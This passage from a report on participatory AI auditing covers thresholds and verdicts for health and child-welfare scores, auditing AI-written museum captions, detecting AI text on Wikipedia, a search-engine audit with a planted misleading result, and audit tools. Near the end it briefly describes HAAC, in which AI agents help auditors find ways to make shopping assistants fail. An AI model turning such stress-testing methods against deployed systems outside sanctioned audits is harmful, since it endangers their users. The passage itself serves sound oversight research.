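One starting point is what happens without the system. If doctors who don't use SPARRA miss a third of the low-access patients at risk, a score that misses a fifth is an improvement, though a patient might still find it unacceptable. For SAM, agreement between human assessors is a sensible reference. If two trained assessors agreed on 80% of children, it would make little sense to require SAM to agree with one of them on 95%.

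The number of people in the data also matters. If the true average risk is 18%, chance alone would usually move the share admitted by no more than about two and a half points either way in a group of 1,000 patients, but could easily move it by ten in a group of 50. Even a perfectly accurate score would then exceed a five-point limit roughly a third of the time in the smaller group. Most participants could not be expected to know this, so the software or a facilitator should warn them when a group is too small for their threshold.

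An auditing tool could also suggest a threshold, but people tend to accept defaults, and an instigator who chose the default could make the test easy to pass. It would help to show participants where a suggested value came from and to have them fix their threshold before they see the result.

### Giving a verdict

A metric and a threshold allow two verdicts, that the system meets the criterion or that it doesn't. The workshop participants wanted a third option for impacts that, in Glasgow's words, "defied a binary categorisation". OwnYourAI calls this option "Conditional" and describes it as meant for cases with insufficient evidence.

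The top-rated SPARRA harm is a case of insufficient evidence, because nobody can test a criterion about low-income patients without data on income. Either a pass or a fail would wrongly imply that someone had checked whether the scores are accurate for those patients. By contrast, an auditor could have plenty of evidence about SAM and still be unsure whether its impact deserves a pass, because the same result might bring one child early help and expose another child's family to stigma.

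A single middle option would mix up the two, and an instigator would not know whether to collect data or to change how people use the system. Participants could also choose it for awkward criteria that would otherwise count as failures. Requiring a reason with every such verdict would reduce both problems. For example, an organisation could see from "Not tested: no income data" that it needs to collect income data, which it could not learn from "conditional" alone.

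Keeping only two grades has some merit because it forces a decision, and because an organisation finds it harder to ignore a fail than a qualified remark. But this argument is strongest when the evidence is good, and the workshops suggest that participants will often set criteria for which evidence is missing.

Di Campli San Vito and colleagues had deposited their paper by 6 February 2026, so the project team knew about the objection before it released the workbench. The University of Glasgow's announcement of 18 February still describes a pass or fail grade. The announcement may simplify what the software offers, but in April Glasgow presented the third option as a suggestion from participants, not as a feature of the tool.

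## How participants audit generated text and search results

Participants auditing a generative AI tool that writes museum catalogue descriptions have to decide what makes a description good before they can judge the tool. Unlike a predicted hospital admission, a description can't be checked against a later event, and two curators could describe the same photograph differently and both do it well. The tool's output also depends on the user's prompt, and a description that suits one reader may be useless to another. Participants also have to notice when a fluent description is wrong, and PHAWM's workshops on search results suggest that they may not.

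### What counts as a good description

In a hypothetical example, a museum has a photograph from the 1880s of a missionary with four African porters. An AI tool writes a description that names the missionary, gives the correct place and date, and refers to the porters as "and others". The description is accurate and would be adequate for an insurance inventory, but it would not help someone trying to trace the porters, and visitors might well object to it on a label.

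Counting errors would miss what descriptions leave out. It would even favour tools that produce vague descriptions, because "group portrait, outdoors" is nearly impossible to get wrong. *ArchiveGPT* (2025), a study of whether experts would trust AI-drafted catalogue entries for archaeological photographs, refers to professional expectations of accuracy, provenance and contextual richness. Accuracy and richness can conflict, since each added detail is another chance for an error. An audit therefore needs criteria for both omissions and errors.

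The prompt can have a large effect on the facts in generated text. In *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) had the model GPT-4o mini write paragraphs for Wikipedia and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the facts agreed with those in a human-written paragraph. In English, the paragraphs scored 0.06 when the prompt gave only the titles of the article and section. The score rose to 0.25 when the prompt also included up to ten questions for the paragraph to answer, and to 0.38 when material from a web search was added as well. When the model summarised an existing article, however, the score stayed at about 0.45 whatever the prompt.

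Auditors should therefore probably worry most about the prompt when the tool has little source material, such as a photograph with no notes, and less when it summarises a letter. The score of 0.06 also shows how hard it is to grade open-ended text automatically. A paragraph full of other true facts would have scored badly too, so the score doesn't mean that 94% of this one was false.

### Scenario, prompts, assessment

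In August 2025, the project ran a workshop for people who work with archives and records. In *Participatory harm auditing of generative AI in cataloguing and description*, Bartliff, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that such professionals find it hard to trust AI output when they can't see how developers built and trained the model. The project's discussion guide, *Example Questions for Workshop Participants*, starts with a poll on people's jobs and use of AI, then a presentation on generative AI and the workbench. Groups then have about 45 minutes to fill three boxes labelled "Scenario", "Prompts" and "Assessment" on a shared board. The guide lists these as "potential" tasks, so the groups may not have followed them exactly.

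For the museum with the missionary's photograph, the boxes might contain the following:

- **Scenario:** online catalogue descriptions of 20,000 photographs, for family and local historians.
- **Prompts:** "Describe this photograph in under 80 words. State only what is visible or in the attached notes. Mention every person, and write 'unidentified' if the notes give no name."
- **Assessment:** at most 2% of descriptions may contain a statement that neither the photograph nor the notes support, and at most 5% may leave out a person.

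The group agrees on the scenario first so that it knows which omissions matter. Writing the prompt before the assessment makes the test fairer, since a tool that left out the porters might include them when asked. But a group could keep adjusting its prompt until the results looked good on its few photographs. It should then test the final prompt on other photographs chosen at random, and run it more than once on some of them, because many generative tools give a different answer each time.

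A proper test would take much longer than 45 minutes, so a workshop of this kind can plan an audit but can hardly complete one. If the group checked 50 descriptions and found no unsupported statements, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, or 1,200 of the 20,000 photographs. To be similarly confident that the rate was below 2%, the group would have to check about 150 descriptions and find none. At five minutes each, that would take more than 12 hours.

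Any verdict would also apply only to the model, prompt and kind of material tested. If the supplier updated the model or the museum started using it on maps, someone would have to test again. They would need the original prompt and outputs to do this, but public descriptions of the workbench don't mention a place to store either.

### The heritage workshops

The project began this work in October 2024 with a workshop on tools that describe images. Bartliff, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *'Gen-AI for Cultural Heritage' Workshop Data 2024 October*, report using Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini 1.5 to prompt discussion. Both models are now well out of date, so any mistakes that participants discussed may no longer be typical. The workshop also covered bias in the collections themselves, which better models won't remove. For example, a tool could accurately repeat a Victorian curator's demeaning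 caption and still do harm.

For the next workshop, a three-hour online session on 10 December 2024, PHAWM invited archivists, curators, librarians and exhibition designers who worked with metadata or the policies around it. Participants sorted and rated their concerns about AI, developed scenarios for an audit and sketched screens for an auditing tool, according to Bartliff, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for Cultural Heritage*. PHAWM's file list for the deposited data includes harm ratings from three groups but scenarios and sketches from only two. Some people may have left, or two groups may have merged. PHAWM told invitees that they would take only one or two of the rated harms forward, so the sketched screens may suit those harms better than others.

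The project held two more online discussions on 1 and 5 August 2025. O'Hara, Soufan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Participatory harm auditing of generative-AI for use in cultural heritage* that the main aim was to find metrics heritage staff could use to audit generative AI. PHAWM recruited people who send, organise or process data for the Museum Data Service and planned hour-long discussions. The information sheet lists five questions about existing quality checks, specialist language, the support an auditor would need, possible harms and guiding values.

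None of the five directly asks for a metric. That may have been sensible, since the SPARRA participants had so much trouble inventing metrics. If a museum already has a second cataloguer check a sample of new entries, it has a metric it could apply to generated entries, even if nobody there calls it a metric. The discussions were entirely spoken, and PHAWM lists a transcript of each among the deposited files.

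The descriptions and file lists for these workshops don't include the number of participants, the concerns they ranked highest, what their screens looked like or the metrics they proposed. These records show that the project took heritage professionals through the early steps of an audit, but not how well the professionals carried out those steps.

### Wikipedia

The project plans to include a focus on health in its Wikipedia use case, according to Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to have published a participatory audit of AI-assisted articles yet. The closest work is a study by Quaremba and colleagues, who are based at the Wikimedia Foundation and King's College London, one of PHAWM's universities. They tested whether software can tell AI-written text from human writing.

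One collection used to test AI-text detectors has 101,940 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Its AI-written texts come from tasks where editors see a use for AI, such as writing a paragraph, summarising an article or making a biased passage neutral. Detectors trained on similar examples were right 78% of the time on average. Those that need no such training were right 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance. Editors therefore can't rely on a detector to find the articles that need an audit.

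Even a perfect detector would only show whether a human or an AI wrote a passage, not whether it is accurate. A paragraph about a disease might harm readers if it is false, whoever wrote it. To judge accuracy, participants would need to know the subject and read the language, and such people may be hard to find for a Wikipedia edition with few editors.

### Auditing a search engine

The project classes search as predictive AI because a search engine ranks existing pages rather than writing new ones. People auditing search face much the same difficulty as the museum's auditors, since the best results for a query depend on what the person wanted. Rezk and colleagues held three workshops on this in late 2025, each two and a half hours long, with 21 people in total. They recruited on a university campus and chose from 32 applicants to get a mix of ages and backgrounds, but 17 of the 21 were under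 35 and many were students or researchers. Each participant was paid £40.

Participants first audited TikTok together against a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act. They then looked at a live Wikipedia search for "chemist", which returned biographies with little diversity in gender or ethnicity, and wrote down what mattered to them in search results. Relevance came up most often, followed by freedom from bias and accuracy. Next, they tried the researchers' search engine, which searched a copy of the English Wikipedia. As in a PHAWM audit, they had set their own standards before judging the system, though the "chemist" search may have influenced those standards. The paper doesn't describe participants turning them into metrics or thresholds.

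The search engine could rank pages in two ways. BM25 looks for pages that contain the words of the query. MonoT5, a neural network, reorders BM25's top 100 results by meaning. For the query "famous doctor", BM25 returned pages that happened to contain those words, while MonoT5 returned mostly biographies. Rezk and colleagues scored both with NDCG, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant results are nearer the top. BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1, though only one researcher had judged which pages were relevant.

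Despite the perfect score, participants saw a problem with the results because the doctors were mostly men and mostly European. One participant also asked how the system measured fame. This supports the case for participatory auditing, because the measure worked as intended but didn't cover what people cared about. An expert could have measured the gender balance too, but only after deciding that it mattered. However, the "chemist" search had already encouraged participants to think about representation.

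The researchers then let participants switch between the two rankers, filter the results and turn on an "auto-fairness" function that evened out representation, for example between countries. People liked seeing more of how the system worked, but often felt that these controls came too late in the process. One compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". This fits the engine's design, because if BM25 leaves a woman's biography out of its top 100, neither MonoT5 nor a filter can put it back. Participants also wanted to know where the articles came from and to have a way to report bad results.

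From the discussions, Rezk and colleagues drew up a taxonomy with four kinds of impact:

| Kind of impact | Examples that participants raised |
|---|---|
| Epistemic (on what people know and believe) | Misinformation, confirmation bias, misplaced trust in poor rankings |
| Representational | Missing minority perspectives, results that are all alike |
| Infrastructural | Unknown sources, no way to contest a result, power in the hands of a few companies |
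| Downstream social | Political polarisation, reinforced stereotypes, unfair advantage for content optimised for AI |

Participants could see some of these impacts in the results, such as the lack of women among the doctors, but no one could observe others, such as polarisation, in an afternoon with a few set queries. The last activity was about search systems in general, so the taxonomy is better read as a list of things to investigate than as findings about this engine. It would still be useful to an auditor, particularly for impacts that build up over many searches and that testing single queries would miss.

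### The result that participants missed

For the final task, participants searched for "Tylenol", an American brand of painkiller, and saw five results from MonoT5. One was a misleading biography that the researchers had planted, which would normally have ranked 17th. Participants at first accepted the results as genuine. They began to question the biography only after facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely at individual results. Some became suspicious, and one thought it might be a publicity stunt.

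Rezk and colleagues argue that participants stopped looking for faults because they trusted MonoT5 after it did well on "famous doctor". Participants had blamed BM25's failures on the limits of a simple machine, but MonoT5's results seemed to them to reflect real understanding. This explanation is plausible, but the workshops can't establish it, because every group did the tasks in the same order and nobody saw a planted result from BM25. Participants may also have been tired by then. Some may not have known what results to expect, because Tylenol is not a common brand in Britain, where the drug is usually called paracetamol.

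Whatever its cause, this failure is serious for a tool that relies on participants to notice problems. It happened even though the participants knew they were auditing, had only five results to check and had facilitators in the room. Someone using the workbench alone at home would have less help. If they recorded no problems, the audit instigator could not tell whether the system was sound or they had missed its faults. Heritage professionals might do better on photographs from their own collections, but a plausible wrong date in a confidently worded caption would still be easy to miss.

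An instigator could estimate how many errors participants miss by planting known ones. In an invented example, the museum adds ten descriptions with known errors to 150 ordinary ones and tells participants that it has done so. They catch six of the ten planted errors and find nine errors in the ordinary descriptions. If the two kinds of error are about equally hard to spot, participants have found about 60% of the real errors, so the ordinary descriptions contain about 15. This estimate is rough because only ten errors were planted, and it could be too low if those were more obvious than the real ones.

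Rezk and colleagues conclude that participatory audits should complement expert audits, not replace them. In their study, participants raised concerns about who was missing from the results, but the researchers had to use their knowledge of the ranker to design a test that exposed its weakness. An organisation that ran only a participatory audit might have missed that weakness.

### Tools that help people find problems

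Two tools from outside the project give users more help finding faults. WeAudit lets people auditing image generators compare images from different prompts side by side, see what other users have found, write a structured report, and discuss and verify each other's findings. Before building WeAudit, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people test an image generator. One started with "An African man and his car" and then added "in the U.S." or "in Africa" to see what changed. A curator could test a description tool the same way, by changing one detail of the prompt at a time.

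Most of the 11 participants drew on their own experience only after the researchers told them to, but when they did, they often found harmful images. Participants in the search workshops also looked more critically once someone had prompted them. Deng and colleagues then had 45 people use WeAudit for three weeks, and the industry practitioners who saw the results found them useful.

The other tool, HAAC (Human-Agent Audit Collaboration), gives some of this work to AI. Park, Barreto and colleagues built it for auditing AI shopping assistants and describe it in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). One AI agent suggests tests, another flags possible failures and a third drafts the report, while the human auditor decides what to test and what to submit. In a study with 71 auditors, the agents' help raised the average success rate of attempts to make the assistant fail from 4.0% to 14.2%.

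But the auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. Something similar happened with MonoT5. An AI agent could point participants to a suspicious caption they would have missed, but if they relied on it, they might overlook whatever it failed to flag. The agent also can't settle whether "and others" is an acceptable way to describe four porters. Park and colleagues leave the final judgement to people, because whether an output is harmful depends on who asked for it and what they will do with it.

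The table compares the two tools with the public descriptions of the PHAWM workbench.

| Function | WeAudit | HAAC | PHAWM workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying out the AI system within the tool | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Help with finding problems | Side-by-side outputs and other users' findings | AI suggests tests and flags possible failures | Guidance on creating metrics, but no help described for spotting faulty outputs |
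| Recording findings | Structured report | Report drafted by AI, which the auditor can edit | Impacts, metrics and pass or fail grades |
| Checking findings with other participants | Discussion and verification | Not a main function | Not described |
| Passing findings to the organisation | Individual reports | Dashboard that combines many audits | The instigator collects the results |

The PHAWM workbench is therefore documented as recording and collecting findings, as these tools do, but not as having their functions for helping people notice faults. Some of those functions would be easy to supply without new software. Deng and colleagues first prototyped the side-by-side comparison by putting two browser windows next to each other, and a museum could do the same.
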